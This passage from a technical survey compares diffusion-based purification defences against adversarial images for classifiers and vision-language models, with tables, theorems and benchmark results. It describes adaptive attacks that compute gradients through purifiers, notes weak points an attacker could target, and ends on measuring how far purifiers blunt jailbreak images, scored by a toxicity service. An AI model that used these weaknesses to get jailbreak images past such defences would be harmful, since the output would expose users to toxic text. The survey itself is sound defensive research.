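The update moves the image slightly toward more probable images and adds fresh noise zᵢ. With 1,000 steps, βᵢ is β(t) divided by 1,000, so it lies between 0.0001 and 0.02. Because the fresh noise is random, two runs of the reverse process from the same starting point end in different images.

### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts this reverse process partway, from a noised copy of the input. It needs a diffusion model already trained on similar images and works as follows:

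1. Choose a noise level t, such as 0.1 or 0.15.
2. Draw noise z and compute x(t) from the input image with the mixing formula. This takes one calculation, however large t is.
3. Run the reverse process from t back to 0. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so t = 0.15 takes about 150 runs of the network.
4. Give the result to the model that the purifier protects.

DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image, but later methods such as DiffCAP and the one in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjust it for each image.

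The mixing formula shows how strongly the noise covers a perturbation. A change of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, on the −1 to 1 scale, and is then multiplied by √α(t) along with the rest of the picture. The table gives the result for the linear schedule.

| Noise level t | α(t) | Noise standard deviation | 8/255 change after shrinking | Noise divided by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.062 | 2.8 |
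| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.059 | 5.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.056 | 8.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.040 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 54 |

At t = 0.15, the noise in a typical pixel is about eight times as large as the attacker's change. An edge between a dark area and a bright one can span most of the −1 to 1 range over many pixels, so it remains recognizable.

The noise hides each separate change but doesn't erase the perturbation's overall pattern. Suppose an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image by the full 8/255. Someone who had both the clean image and the perturbation could test for the pattern by subtracting the clean image from the noisy one, flipping the sign of each difference where the perturbation is negative, and adding up the results. At t = 0.15, the perturbation would contribute about 47 times as much to this sum as the noise typically does.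 The denoiser has to remove the pattern. It was trained only on clean images with Gaussian noise added, and it tends to treat a faint, unnatural pattern as more noise. An attacker who can compute gradients through the denoiser can search for patterns that it keeps.

### Two theorems and their limits

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One compares the distribution p of clean images with the distribution q of attacked images. Let pₜ and qₜ be the same distributions after noising to level t. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. It never increases as noise is added:

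d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) = −½ β(t) · E‖ ∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ ‖² ≤ 0

The expectation E is an average over noised clean images, and the two gradients are the scores of the two distributions. As long as the scores differ, adding noise brings the distributions closer. With enough noise, a denoiser trained on clean images should therefore work almost as well on attacked ones.

This applies to whole populations of images. It doesn't specify how close the distributions are at the defender's chosen noise level, and they are guaranteed to be nearly identical only near t = 1, where the picture is gone too. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular image will still show the same thing after purification. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a distribution that has two peaks, at 1 and −1. Once noised, a sample from the peak at 1 can follow a reverse path that ends at −1, producing a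 probable sample of the wrong class.

The other theorem limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. If δ is the perturbation, then with a probability the user can set,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α(t) − 1) · C₁ + γ(t) · C₂

where γ(t) = −½ log α(t). The constant C₁ grows with the number of pixel values and the required probability, and C₂ comes from an assumed limit on the size of the score. Both of the last two terms grow with t, so this theorem favors little noise while the other favors a lot. Nie and colleagues conclude that the best noise level lies somewhere in between.

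The bound is too loose to show where. For a 224 × 224 image at t = 0.15, its first two terms alone allow a typical error of about 102 out of 255 in every pixel value. For most photographs, a plain grey image would have a smaller error than that. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also point out that the bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, the distance before purification, so it can't show that purifying brings an image closer to the original. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, blame this limitation for DiffPure's poor image quality. That doesn't follow, because the actual error can be far below a loose upper limit.

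### The scores reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure in front of image classifiers, measuring each robust accuracy on 512 test images. They used CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, computing gradients through the purifier and averaging them over 20 draws. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same type in their comparison.

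| Dataset and classifier | Budget | t | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best adversarial training (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 0.15 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 0.15 | 71.2 | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 0.15 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 35.5 |

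A stronger attack by Li and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 46%, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The grey-box results are less open to this objection. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, which reduced its undefended accuracy to zero. When DiffPure purified the same attacked images first, accuracy was 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 67.0% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, about the same as clean accuracy.

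DiffPure's accuracy varied less between types of attack than that of adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against perturbations limited to 8/255 kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with that limit, but only 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure at t = 0.125 scored 70.0% and 55.0% in the same two tests. It cannot defend against changes in color, however, because the diffusion model is sensitive to color.

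### Fewer steps

DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to t, because each step of the reverse process runs the network once. The random update given above can't simply take larger steps, since it is accurate only when each step removes a little noise. DDIM, a sampler that can skip steps, reuses the network's predictions. It computes the clean estimate x̂₀, then mixes the predicted noise back in at a lower level s:

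x(s) = √α(s) · x̂₀ + √(1 − α(s)) · ẑ

With a single step, s is 0 and the output is x̂₀ itself. Li and colleagues compared the two samplers on CIFAR-10 after adding noise up to t = 0.1. They measured robust accuracy, given in percent, against PGD with a budget of 8/255, 200 updates and 20 draws per update.

| Reverse steps | Random sampler, clean | Random sampler, robust | DDIM, clean | DDIM, robust |
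|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5 | 45.8 | 93.5 | 41.2 |
| 10 | 84.8 | 41.0 | 92.2 | 41.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 31.3 | 92.4 | 42.2 |
| 1 | 17.6 | not tested | 91.8 | 41.4 |

Going from 100 steps to one lowered DDIM's clean accuracy by less than two points and barely changed its robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues had warned against reverse processes without fresh noise, since theirs scored 39.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.6% for the random version. Under the stronger attack, the random sampler led by less than five points, so much of its apparent advantage probably came from being hard to attack. One-step purification therefore looks like a good tradeoff for small pictures of animals and vehicles, but CIFAR-10 can't show whether the blurring in a one-step estimate would make printed words illegible.

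*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also tries to shorten the process, using a guided one-step purifier that reportedly stayed robust.

### Keeping the result close to the input

The reverse process in DiffPure knows the input only through its noised copy. If the noise has covered the detail that separates two similar objects, the model may restore the wrong one. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, the 2022 paper that introduced GDMP, adds a pull toward the input. At each reverse step, the ordinary update has a mean μ and a variance Σ, and GDMP shifts the mean to

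μ − s · Σ · ∇D( x(t), x_in(t) )

where x_in(t) is the input noised to the same level, D is a distance between images and s is the guidance scale. The reasoning in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) is that an attacked image is still close to the clean one, so staying near it also keeps the result near the clean image.

GDMP also purifies in several rounds. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes a version that noises the image to t = 0.036, denoises it and repeats this four times. The noise in each round has a standard deviation of only about 0.13, but small errors add up over the rounds. The guidance is meant to limit this drift.

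But the guidance also pulls the image toward the perturbation. The GDMP paper warns that too large a guidance scale preserves the attack. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that such guidance can even strengthen the perturbation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports that when Lee and Kim tested GDMP with better gradients, it was most robust without guidance.

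Lin, Tao and colleagues compare images by a classifier's outputs instead of their pixels. They train the classifier to give similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of a picture, so its guidance should preserve the content but not the perturbation. The approach suits tasks with a fixed list of classes, but a VLM user may ask about a price or a face in the background, which class labels don't cover.

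NADD, the 2026 method from Nguyen and colleagues, also controls the distance but sets a minimum as well as a maximum:

κ_min < distance(purified image, original image) < κ_max

The allowed results form a ring around the original. The outer limit is meant to preserve the content, and the inner limit is meant to reduce the chance that the result lands in the nearby region where the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants. The defender doesn't have the original, so any correction must rely on the possibly attacked input. NADD applies its correction gradually during the reverse process, which lets it use more noise than DiffPure without losing as much content. It also adds extra noise during this process.

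NADD also replaces the diffusion model. Its model, from the EDM family, needs 29 steps for an ImageNet picture and takes 1.08 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, while DiffPure with 100 steps takes 4.13 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and call it a record. DiffPure's original 44.4% with one classifier was nominally higher, so whether the new result is a record depends on which evaluation of DiffPure a reader accepts.

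### Optimizing the image directly

Likelihood maximization (LM), from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), does away with the reverse process. It treats the pixels as the unknowns and searches for a nearby image that the diffusion model finds more probable:

minimize E‖ z − ẑ( √α(t) · x̂ + √(1 − α(t)) · z, t ) ‖², with x̂ within a set distance η of the input

This is the network's training loss, except that the network stays fixed and the image x̂ changes. In each update, LM adds random noise to the current image and has the network predict that noise. It then changes the pixels in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. A low loss means the image resembles the training pictures, because the loss sets a lower limit on the logarithm of the image's probability. LM works much like PGD, but the defender uses it to make the image more typical of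 the training pictures.

LM's limit η prevents the large changes in content that can occur when DiffPure rebuilds a heavily noised image. But a more probable image isn't necessarily the right one, because the model may also assign low probability to an unusual but genuine detail, such as a misspelled name on a sign.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, keep the idea of updating the image directly but use several noise levels at once. At a high level, the denoiser returns a smooth estimate with little of the perturbation and few details. At a low level, it returns a sharper estimate that may still contain part of the attack. With two levels, TARO combines the coarse estimate u_c and the fine estimate u_f into a target:

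target = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

It then moves the image toward this target, draws new noise and repeats the process. Suppose the coarse estimate of a pixel value is 100 and the fine one is 110. The target is 105 with γ = 0.5 and 115 with γ = 1.5. Values of γ above 1 exaggerate the detail that the coarse estimate lost, along with any of the attack that remains in the fine estimate. If 2 of the 10 levels of difference come from the perturbation, γ = 1.5 turns them into 3.

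Wesego and Rooshenas found that moderate values worked best against perturbations with a per-pixel limit. Perturbations with a limit on total squared change needed a stronger correction, and penalizing disagreement between the estimates helped keep that correction stable. TARO needs no examples of attacks, though it can be combined with a model trained on them. It had higher robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers against attacks with a per-pixel limit. Wesego and Rooshenas also caution that a purifier with an optimization loop can seem far more robust than it is if the attacker's gradients don't pass through the loop correctly.

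### Training on attacked images

All the methods so far use a denoiser that has seen only clean pictures with Gaussian noise. ADBM, from Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoiser to remove perturbations too. The name stands for adversarial diffusion bridge model, and the bridge is a path from noised attacked images to clean ones. If purification starts at noise level T, the training input at a level t between 0 and T is

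x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z + k(t) · δ

k(t) = α(T) · (1 − α(t)) / ( √α(t) · (1 − α(T)) )

At t = T, k equals √α(T), so the training input is exactly what a purifier would get by adding noise to an attacked image. At t = 0, k is zero and only the clean image remains. For T = 0.1, k falls from 0.95 at t = T to about 0.26 halfway back to t = 0. The network must predict the noise plus a matching share of the perturbation, so it learns to subtract both.

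Li and colleagues make the training perturbations by running three PGD updates against a fixed classifier that receives the denoised image. They keep the noise and the noise level the same during each attack, which avoids averaging over many draws. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the original training.

Li and colleagues prove that if the training loss fell to zero, a single DDIM step would restore the clean image exactly. In practice the loss can't reach zero, since different combinations of image, noise and perturbation can produce the same noisy input. On CIFAR-10, ADBM reached 47.7% robust accuracy against their 200-update PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.9% compared with 92.5%. ADBM also did better than DiffPure against two types of perturbation absent from its training, and one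 fine-tuned purifier worked about as well in front of other classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest the approach for large general-purpose models, but they tested it on classifiers.

CoDefend, from Zhu and colleagues, is designed for VLMs. It builds on InstructPix2Pix, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which holds 4 numbers for each 8 × 8 block of pixels instead of 192. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the model on pairs of attacked and clean images, with the loss

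‖ z − ẑ( noised latent of the clean image, t, latent of the attacked image, instruction ) ‖²

The network learns to generate the clean image, given the attacked image and an instruction to remove adversarial noise. The attacked image gives it much more information about the content than DiffPure's noised copy would, but the perturbation also enters the network directly, because no noise is added to the attacked latent. CoDefend therefore relies on having learned to ignore the kinds of perturbation it encounters. Zhu and colleagues report that it also works against attacks absent from its training, in image captioning and question answering. Separately, small print may be lost because the compression reduces the image to so few numbers.

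CoDefend also uses a language model, LLaMA-2 7B, to write a short protective prefix that goes before the user's question. Zhu and colleagues trained this model on prefixes they had optimized to help two open VLMs answer questions about purified images correctly. Because the prefix may help, a test of the whole system doesn't measure the image purifier alone.

### Purifying the embedding instead of the image

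CLIPure, which Mingkun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, purifies an image's CLIP embedding instead of its pixels. Before CLIP compares this embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", CLIPure moves it in small steps toward more probable embeddings, changing its direction but not its length. One version estimates these probabilities with a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings. A simpler version, without a diffusion model, moves the embedding toward that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a".

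An embedding has hundreds of numbers, while a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528, so these steps take little computation. But CLIPure works on a single embedding for the whole picture, while VLMs such as LLaVA use a separate vector for each patch. To protect such a model this way, a defender would need access to its internals and a method that purifies hundreds of patch vectors together.

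## Choosing how much noise to add

If a diffusion purifier's noise level t is too low, enough of the perturbation survives to mislead the vision-language model. Raising t too far destroys image details, which the diffusion model then replaces with plausible ones that may be wrong.

### Tuning one level for all images

Most purifiers use one fixed noise level. Their designers purify clean and attacked images at several levels, then pick one that gives high robust accuracy without losing too much clean accuracy. The table shows DiffPure's results, in percent, at different levels in three tests. Nie and colleagues ran the tests on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, using BPDA and averaging over draws. The ImageNet figures come from *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which used PGD with 20 updates and 20 draws per update.

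| Task | Budget | t | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8/255 | 0.075 | 91.0 | 77.4 |
| | | 0.1 | 89.0 | 81.4 |
| CelebA-HQ, glasses or no glasses | 16/255 | 0.4 | 93.9 | 89.5 |
| | | 0.5 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8/255 | 0.2 | 74.0 | 40.6 |
| | | 0.3 | 72.9 | 48.2 |
| | | 0.4 | 61.7 | 41.7 |

On ImageNet, raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by about one point and raised robust accuracy by nearly eight. At 0.4, both fell because the purifier was destroying content in clean and attacked images alike. The attack was no more effective than before, since robust accuracy still rose slightly as a share of clean accuracy, from 66% to 68%.

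The best noise level for one kind of image can be far too high or too low for another. A feature in a 256 × 256 image covers 64 times as many pixels as the same feature in a 32 × 32 image, and averaging over that many more pixels makes independent noise eight times smaller. Glasses in a large image of a face therefore stay recognizable at a noise level that would make a frog in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image unrecognizable.

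The right level also depends on the perturbation budget. At low levels, the noise grows roughly in proportion to t, so if the budget doubles, the defender has to about double t to hide the perturbation equally well. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested two fixed levels on image captioning with LLaVA-1.5. Clean images without a purifier scored 115.5 on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people. Under attack, t = 0.02 scored about 6 points higher than t = 0.075 at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, but 6.5 points lower at 8/255. The 8/255 attack also used BPDA, so the budget was not the only difference.

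The right amount of noise also depends on the task. At t = 0.075, DiffPure lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on clean images by 7.2 points for general questions about photographs and by 16.2 points for questions about text in them. Noise at this level has a standard deviation of about 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the strokes of a printed letter may be only a few pixels wide.

Nguyen and colleagues' NADD method adds more noise and then corrects the result. They suspect that the extra noise also helps by misleading attackers who rely on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, high noise levels help partly by making an effective perturbation harder to find, not only by removing it.

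### DiffCAP's stopping rule

DiffCAP, the purifier that Fu and colleagues designed for VLMs, chooses a level for each image. The idea is that a perturbation is fragile, so a little noise changes an attacked image's embedding sharply. Once the noise has disrupted the perturbation, adding slightly more should change the embedding much less. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the image's embedding with a CLIP encoder. By default this is ViT-B/32, a fairly small one.
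2. Raise t by 0.01, noise the image to the new level and compute the embedding again.
3. Compare the new embedding with the previous one. If their cosine similarity is below 0.96, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop adding noise and run the diffusion model's reverse process back to t = 0, in steps of 0.015.

A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees between the embeddings. The search takes little compute because it runs only the encoder, and the much slower diffusion model starts only after the noise level is chosen.

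DiffCAP usually stops adding noise well below 0.075, the level Fu and colleagues use for DiffPure. They report that this saves about two-thirds of the diffusion steps. DiffCAP also scored higher than DiffPure in captioning and question answering. However, 0.075 is a questionable reference for photographs because Nie and colleagues tuned it on CIFAR-10 and used 0.15 for ImageNet. They write that 0.075 works best against perturbations with a per-pixel limit and 0.1 against those with a limit on total squared change, but their main tests use 0.1 for the first kind and 0.075 for the second.

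DiffCAP's advantage shrinks when DiffPure uses a better fixed noise level. In the captioning test with a budget of 2/255, DiffCAP led DiffPure by 11.2 points when DiffPure used a level of 0.075, and by 5.2 points when it used 0.02. The comparison includes no level in between, so it doesn't show how much DiffCAP gains from adjusting the level for each image and how much from using less noise overall.

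An embedding can be stable under noise and still be wrong. If an attacker optimizes a perturbation to withstand noise, the embedding may hardly change as noise is added, and DiffCAP will stop adding noise early. The published algorithm sends the denoiser the earlier of the last two images compared, so an input that passes the similarity test at the first step would get no noise at all.

For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum level of 0.04 by hand to ensure enough denoising. A defender rarely knows the budget in advance, so the stopping rule still requires some tuning.

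### Calibrating the threshold

Fu and colleagues derived the threshold of 0.96 from a separate procedure on 100 random pairs of clean and attacked images. They noised both images in each pair step by step and recorded the similarity between consecutive embeddings. At low noise, the clean and attacked images have different distributions of similarities. The procedure stops at the first noise level where the two distributions are statistically indistinguishable, and the threshold is the average similarity of the clean images at that level.

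The threshold varied little, at 0.958 ± 0.003 with 100, 200 or 300 pairs and three random seeds, and between 0.956 and 0.967 across five different CLIP encoders. It varied somewhat more with the type of picture. Calibration gave 0.95 for ImageNet photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of object. Fu and colleagues suggest that color and texture give a photograph redundant cues, so its embedding stabilizes more easily.

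Raising the threshold usually adds more noise, and this had opposite effects on the two types of picture. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that CLIP labeled correctly at an attack budget of 4/255.

| Defense | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 63.5 | 50.1 |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.95 | 69.2 | 51.9 |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.96 | 67.6 | 52.5 |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.97 | 66.7 | 53.1 |

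In both cases the calibrated threshold did best of the three, though the differences were small. All of these pictures show objects, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold works for a page of small print.

The right threshold also depends on the step size. A larger step changes the image more, so consecutive embeddings are less similar and the process stops later. Doubling the step for speed without changing the threshold may therefore add too much noise. With the threshold at 0.96, step sizes between 0.005 and 0.015 all did better than DiffPure.

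### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues support DiffCAP with a theorem about classification with CLIP, which picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. According to the theorem, adding enough noise makes the correct label the most probable again, even before denoising. The theorem builds on a 2019 result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter about randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

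Suppose that, when noise is added to the clean image, the classifier gives the correct label with a probability of at least p₁ and any other label with a probability of at most p₂. For a perturbation δ, the correct label remains the most probable if

σ(t) > 2‖δ‖ / ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The noise relative to the picture is σ(t) = √((1 − α(t)) / α(t)), since the mixing formula also fades the picture. Using this ratio assumes that fading alone doesn't change the classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a normal quantile, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The more reliably the classifier recognizes noisy images, the larger the gap between the quantiles, and the less noise the theorem requires.

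For a 224 × 224 color image and a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values can change by 0.0314 on the −1 to 1 scale. If all of them do, the perturbation's length is

‖δ‖ = 0.0314 · √150,528 ≈ 12.2

At t = 0.075, σ is about 0.26, so the gap would have to be about 2 · 12.2 / 0.26, or 95. If the gap is split evenly around zero, the classifier's error rate on noisy copies would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁹², which no real classifier achieves. At t = 0.02, the required gap is over 300.

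The calculation can also run the other way, from a gap to a guaranteed level. With the linear schedule, the lowest guaranteed level is the solution of

0.1 t + 9.95 t² = log(1 + σ²)

where σ is the minimum noise from the inequality above.

| Gap between quantiles | Probability of the correct label | Noise needed (σ) | Guaranteed level t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 − 10⁻⁴⁹² | 0.26 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 99.87% | 4.1 | 0.53 |
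| 2 | 84% | 12.2 | 0.70 |

Even a generous gap of 6 gives a guaranteed level of about 0.53. The noise at that level is four times the difference between mid-grey and white, and a classifier would still have to be right 99.87% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the same probabilities hold at every level up to t = 1, where almost none of the picture is left.

The paper also requires the schedule's smallest value, β_min = 0.1, to be at least log(1 + σ²). This condition fails in the example with a gap of 6, where log(1 + σ²) is 2.86, but it is stricter than necessary. Its only purpose is to keep the guaranteed level at or below 1, and for that log(1 + σ²) only has to be at most 0.1 + 9.95 = 10.05. The theorem therefore still applies if its other assumptions hold, but the level it guarantees is far above those at which DiffCAP works.

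A companion theorem concerns the stopping rule. If the encoder responds smoothly to changes in the image and the same random noise is used at every level, the expected change in the embedding over a small step has an upper limit proportional to

β(t) · √( α(t) / (1 − α(t)) )

Fu and colleagues prove that this quantity always falls as t rises, so embeddings should stabilize as noise accumulates. At low noise levels, though, it falls only about 3%, from 6.43 at t = 0.02 to 6.22 at t = 0.075. The proof also assumes smoothness only above the level that the recovery theorem guarantees. Neither theorem explains why DiffCAP works at low noise, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

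### More noise where the classifier looks

Pei and colleagues' Divide-and-Conquer method varies the amount of noise across an image. They reason that a perturbation does the most damage in the regions that most influence the classifier. The method therefore adds strong noise to those regions, which should disrupt the attack, and weak noise elsewhere to preserve the rest of the image.

To find those regions, the method runs the classifier once and measures how strongly each part of the image activates it. It does this at several depths in the network, enlarges the resulting maps to the size of the image and marks every area that exceeds a threshold in at least one map. If the mask M is 1 in the marked areas and 0 elsewhere, the noised image is

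x(t_high) · M + x(t_low) · (1 − M)

On ImageNet, t_high is 0.4 and t_low is 0.2. On CIFAR-10, they are 0.2 and 0.05.

An ordinary diffusion model needs the same noise level everywhere in the image, so the purifier denoises in two stages. From t_high down to t_low, the model rebuilds only the marked areas. At each step, the purifier fills in the rest with the input image noised to the current level, as in inpainting. From t_low onward, the model denoises the whole image as usual.

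The rebuilt areas may match the surrounding texture but not the meaning of the picture. An existing remedy adds a little noise and repeats each step about 20 times. Pei and colleagues' method instead jumps ten steps back toward noise and returns in a single DDIM step, which needs only one extra run of the network. They report that this cuts computing time and memory by 90%, making it practical to compute gradients for an adaptive attack.

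In an ImageNet test, Divide-and-Conquer had 74.5% clean accuracy and 60.1% robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 72.9% and 48.2% for DiffPure at its best noise level. The gain in robust accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Divide-and-Conquer had 59.4% and DiffPure had 56.8% with the same budget and 200 PGD updates. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 90.1% for DiffPure. Divide-and-Conquer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much higher under AutoAttack, at 80.5%, but the estimate of its robustness should still be no higher than 59.4%, because PGD did more damage.

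The regions that influence the answer most tend to contain the content needed to get it right, so when a VLM has to read a price, the mask may put the strongest noise on the digits. The purifier also computes the mask from the attacked image, so an attacker who knows the method can try to shift the mask.

### Estimating a level from the score

SSNI, from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, gives each image a single noise level based on a diffusion model's estimate of how unusual the image is. To show why this is needed, the paper gives the example of a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that the classifier labeled a frog after purification at t = 0.1 but correctly labeled a dog at t = 0.06.

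SSNI measures the length of the score, a vector that points toward more probable images. Clean images tend to have short scores because they are already fairly probable. In a test with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8/255, larger perturbations gave longer scores. The length also depends on the noise level at which the network computes the score, so SSNI averages the score over levels between 0 and 0.02. Using a single level instead improved clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy.

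The main version of SSNI converts the length n of this average into a noise level with an S-shaped curve:

t(x) = (t* + b) / ( 1 + exp( −(n − μ) / 20 ) )

Here t* is the usual fixed level and μ is the average length for 5,000 clean images. The constant b allows the level to exceed t* for heavily perturbed images. If t* is 0.1 and b is 0, the level is 0.05 for an image of average length, 0.088 for one with a length 40 above average, and 0.012 for one with a length 40 below average.

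The table shows how SSNI affects three purifiers, in percent. The attack was PGD through the whole defense, with 20 draws per update. It used a budget of 8/255 and 200 updates on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 20 updates on ImageNet. Lee and Kim's method purifies in several rounds.

| Purifier and dataset | Clean, fixed level | Clean, SSNI | Robust, fixed level | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 48.6 |
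| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 68.2 | 70.3 | 30.3 | 33.7 |
| GDMP, ImageNet | 74.2 | 75.1 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Lee and Kim, ImageNet | 70.2 | 72.7 | 42.5 | 43.5 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the benefit for both DiffPure and Lee and Kim's method is in clean accuracy, as expected if clean images now get less noise. GDMP gains more robustness, but its robustness was low to begin with. With DiffPure, the estimate adds about half a second per CIFAR-10 image and five seconds per ImageNet image, which previously took nine seconds.

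An image can also look unusual without being under attack. A model trained on photographs may assign a low probability to a screenshot or a scanned form, so SSNI could add extra noise to it even though its small details matter. Lin and colleagues found that, on web-shop pages, estimating noise levels and masks from the input made a purifier no more robust than using a fixed noise level.

### Weighting the noise by frequency

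*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes that common attacks concentrate their changes in high frequencies, where photographs have little content. It argues that uniform noise needlessly damages the low frequencies that carry a picture's main shapes.

Their method uses a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MANI-Pure groups the waves into eight frequency bands, computes the average magnitude Mᵢ in each and gives weaker bands more weight:

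wᵢ = 1 / ( Mᵢ^γ + ε₀ )

The small constant ε₀ prevents division by zero. Values of γ between 1.6 and 1.8 worked best. With γ = 1.6, a band with an average magnitude of 10 gets about 40 times the weight of a band with an average magnitude of 100. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the purifier multiplies its Gaussian noise by this map.

That last step doesn't aim the noise at particular frequencies. The noise z is independent from pixel to pixel, and multiplying it by W makes it stronger in some places than in others. For any fixed map, its expected power is the same at every frequency (u, v):

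E |F(W · z)(u, v)|² = Σ W²

where F is the Fourier transform and the sum runs over all pixels. The map can still help if it happens to put more noise where the perturbation is strong, but this is a different mechanism from the one the paper describes.

MANI-Pure combines the noise map with an earlier method, FreqPure. At each step of the reverse process, FreqPure restores the input's low-frequency magnitudes and keeps the low-frequency phases close to the input's, so the diffusion model can freely change only the high frequencies. Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10, with CLIP as the classifier and PGD with a budget of 8/255. The results are in percent.

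| Noise map | FreqPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Yes | No | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| No | Yes | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 94.1 | 91.0 |

The noise map alone added about 0.8 points to each accuracy, while FreqPure alone added about 5. Most of the robustness gain therefore comes from protecting the low frequencies during denoising. On ImageNet, under PGD with a budget of 4/255, the full method kept 67.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.0% for DiffPure.

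The PGD attack made 10 updates with 10 draws each. On CIFAR-10 it lowered DiffPure's accuracy by one point, whereas the 200-update attack in the SSNI tests reduced its accuracy to 48%, though with a different classifier. The PGD attack is too weak to show which purifier would best resist a determined attacker. Such an attacker would also have an obvious target in FreqPure, which deliberately preserves the input's low-frequency content, including any part of the perturbation there.

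## Measuring how much of a jailbreak is removed

Most tests of purifiers check whether a model still gives the right answer about an attacked image. A jailbreak test instead has to judge whether the model's text is harmful, and models write some harmful text even when the image is unaltered.

### The toxicity test

Two detailed tests of diffusion purifiers against jailbreak images use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Qi and colleagues took a subset of 1,225 especially provocative prompts and gave the model each one with the same image. They sent every continuation to Perspective API, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1 on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, profanity, threat and sexually explicit content. The attack succeeds if any score is above 0.5. They ran the whole set three times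 and averaged the success rates.

The rate for a clean image varies widely between models. It is 34.8% for MiniGPT-4, while Wang and colleagues measured 50.5% for InternVL2, another open VLM, and 57.7% for LLaVA-1.5. A rate of 50% after purification would therefore be a complete success on InternVL2 but a poor result on MiniGPT-4.

A fairer measure is the share of the attack's added success that the purifier removes:

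share removed = (attacked rate − purified rate) / (attacked rate − clean rate)

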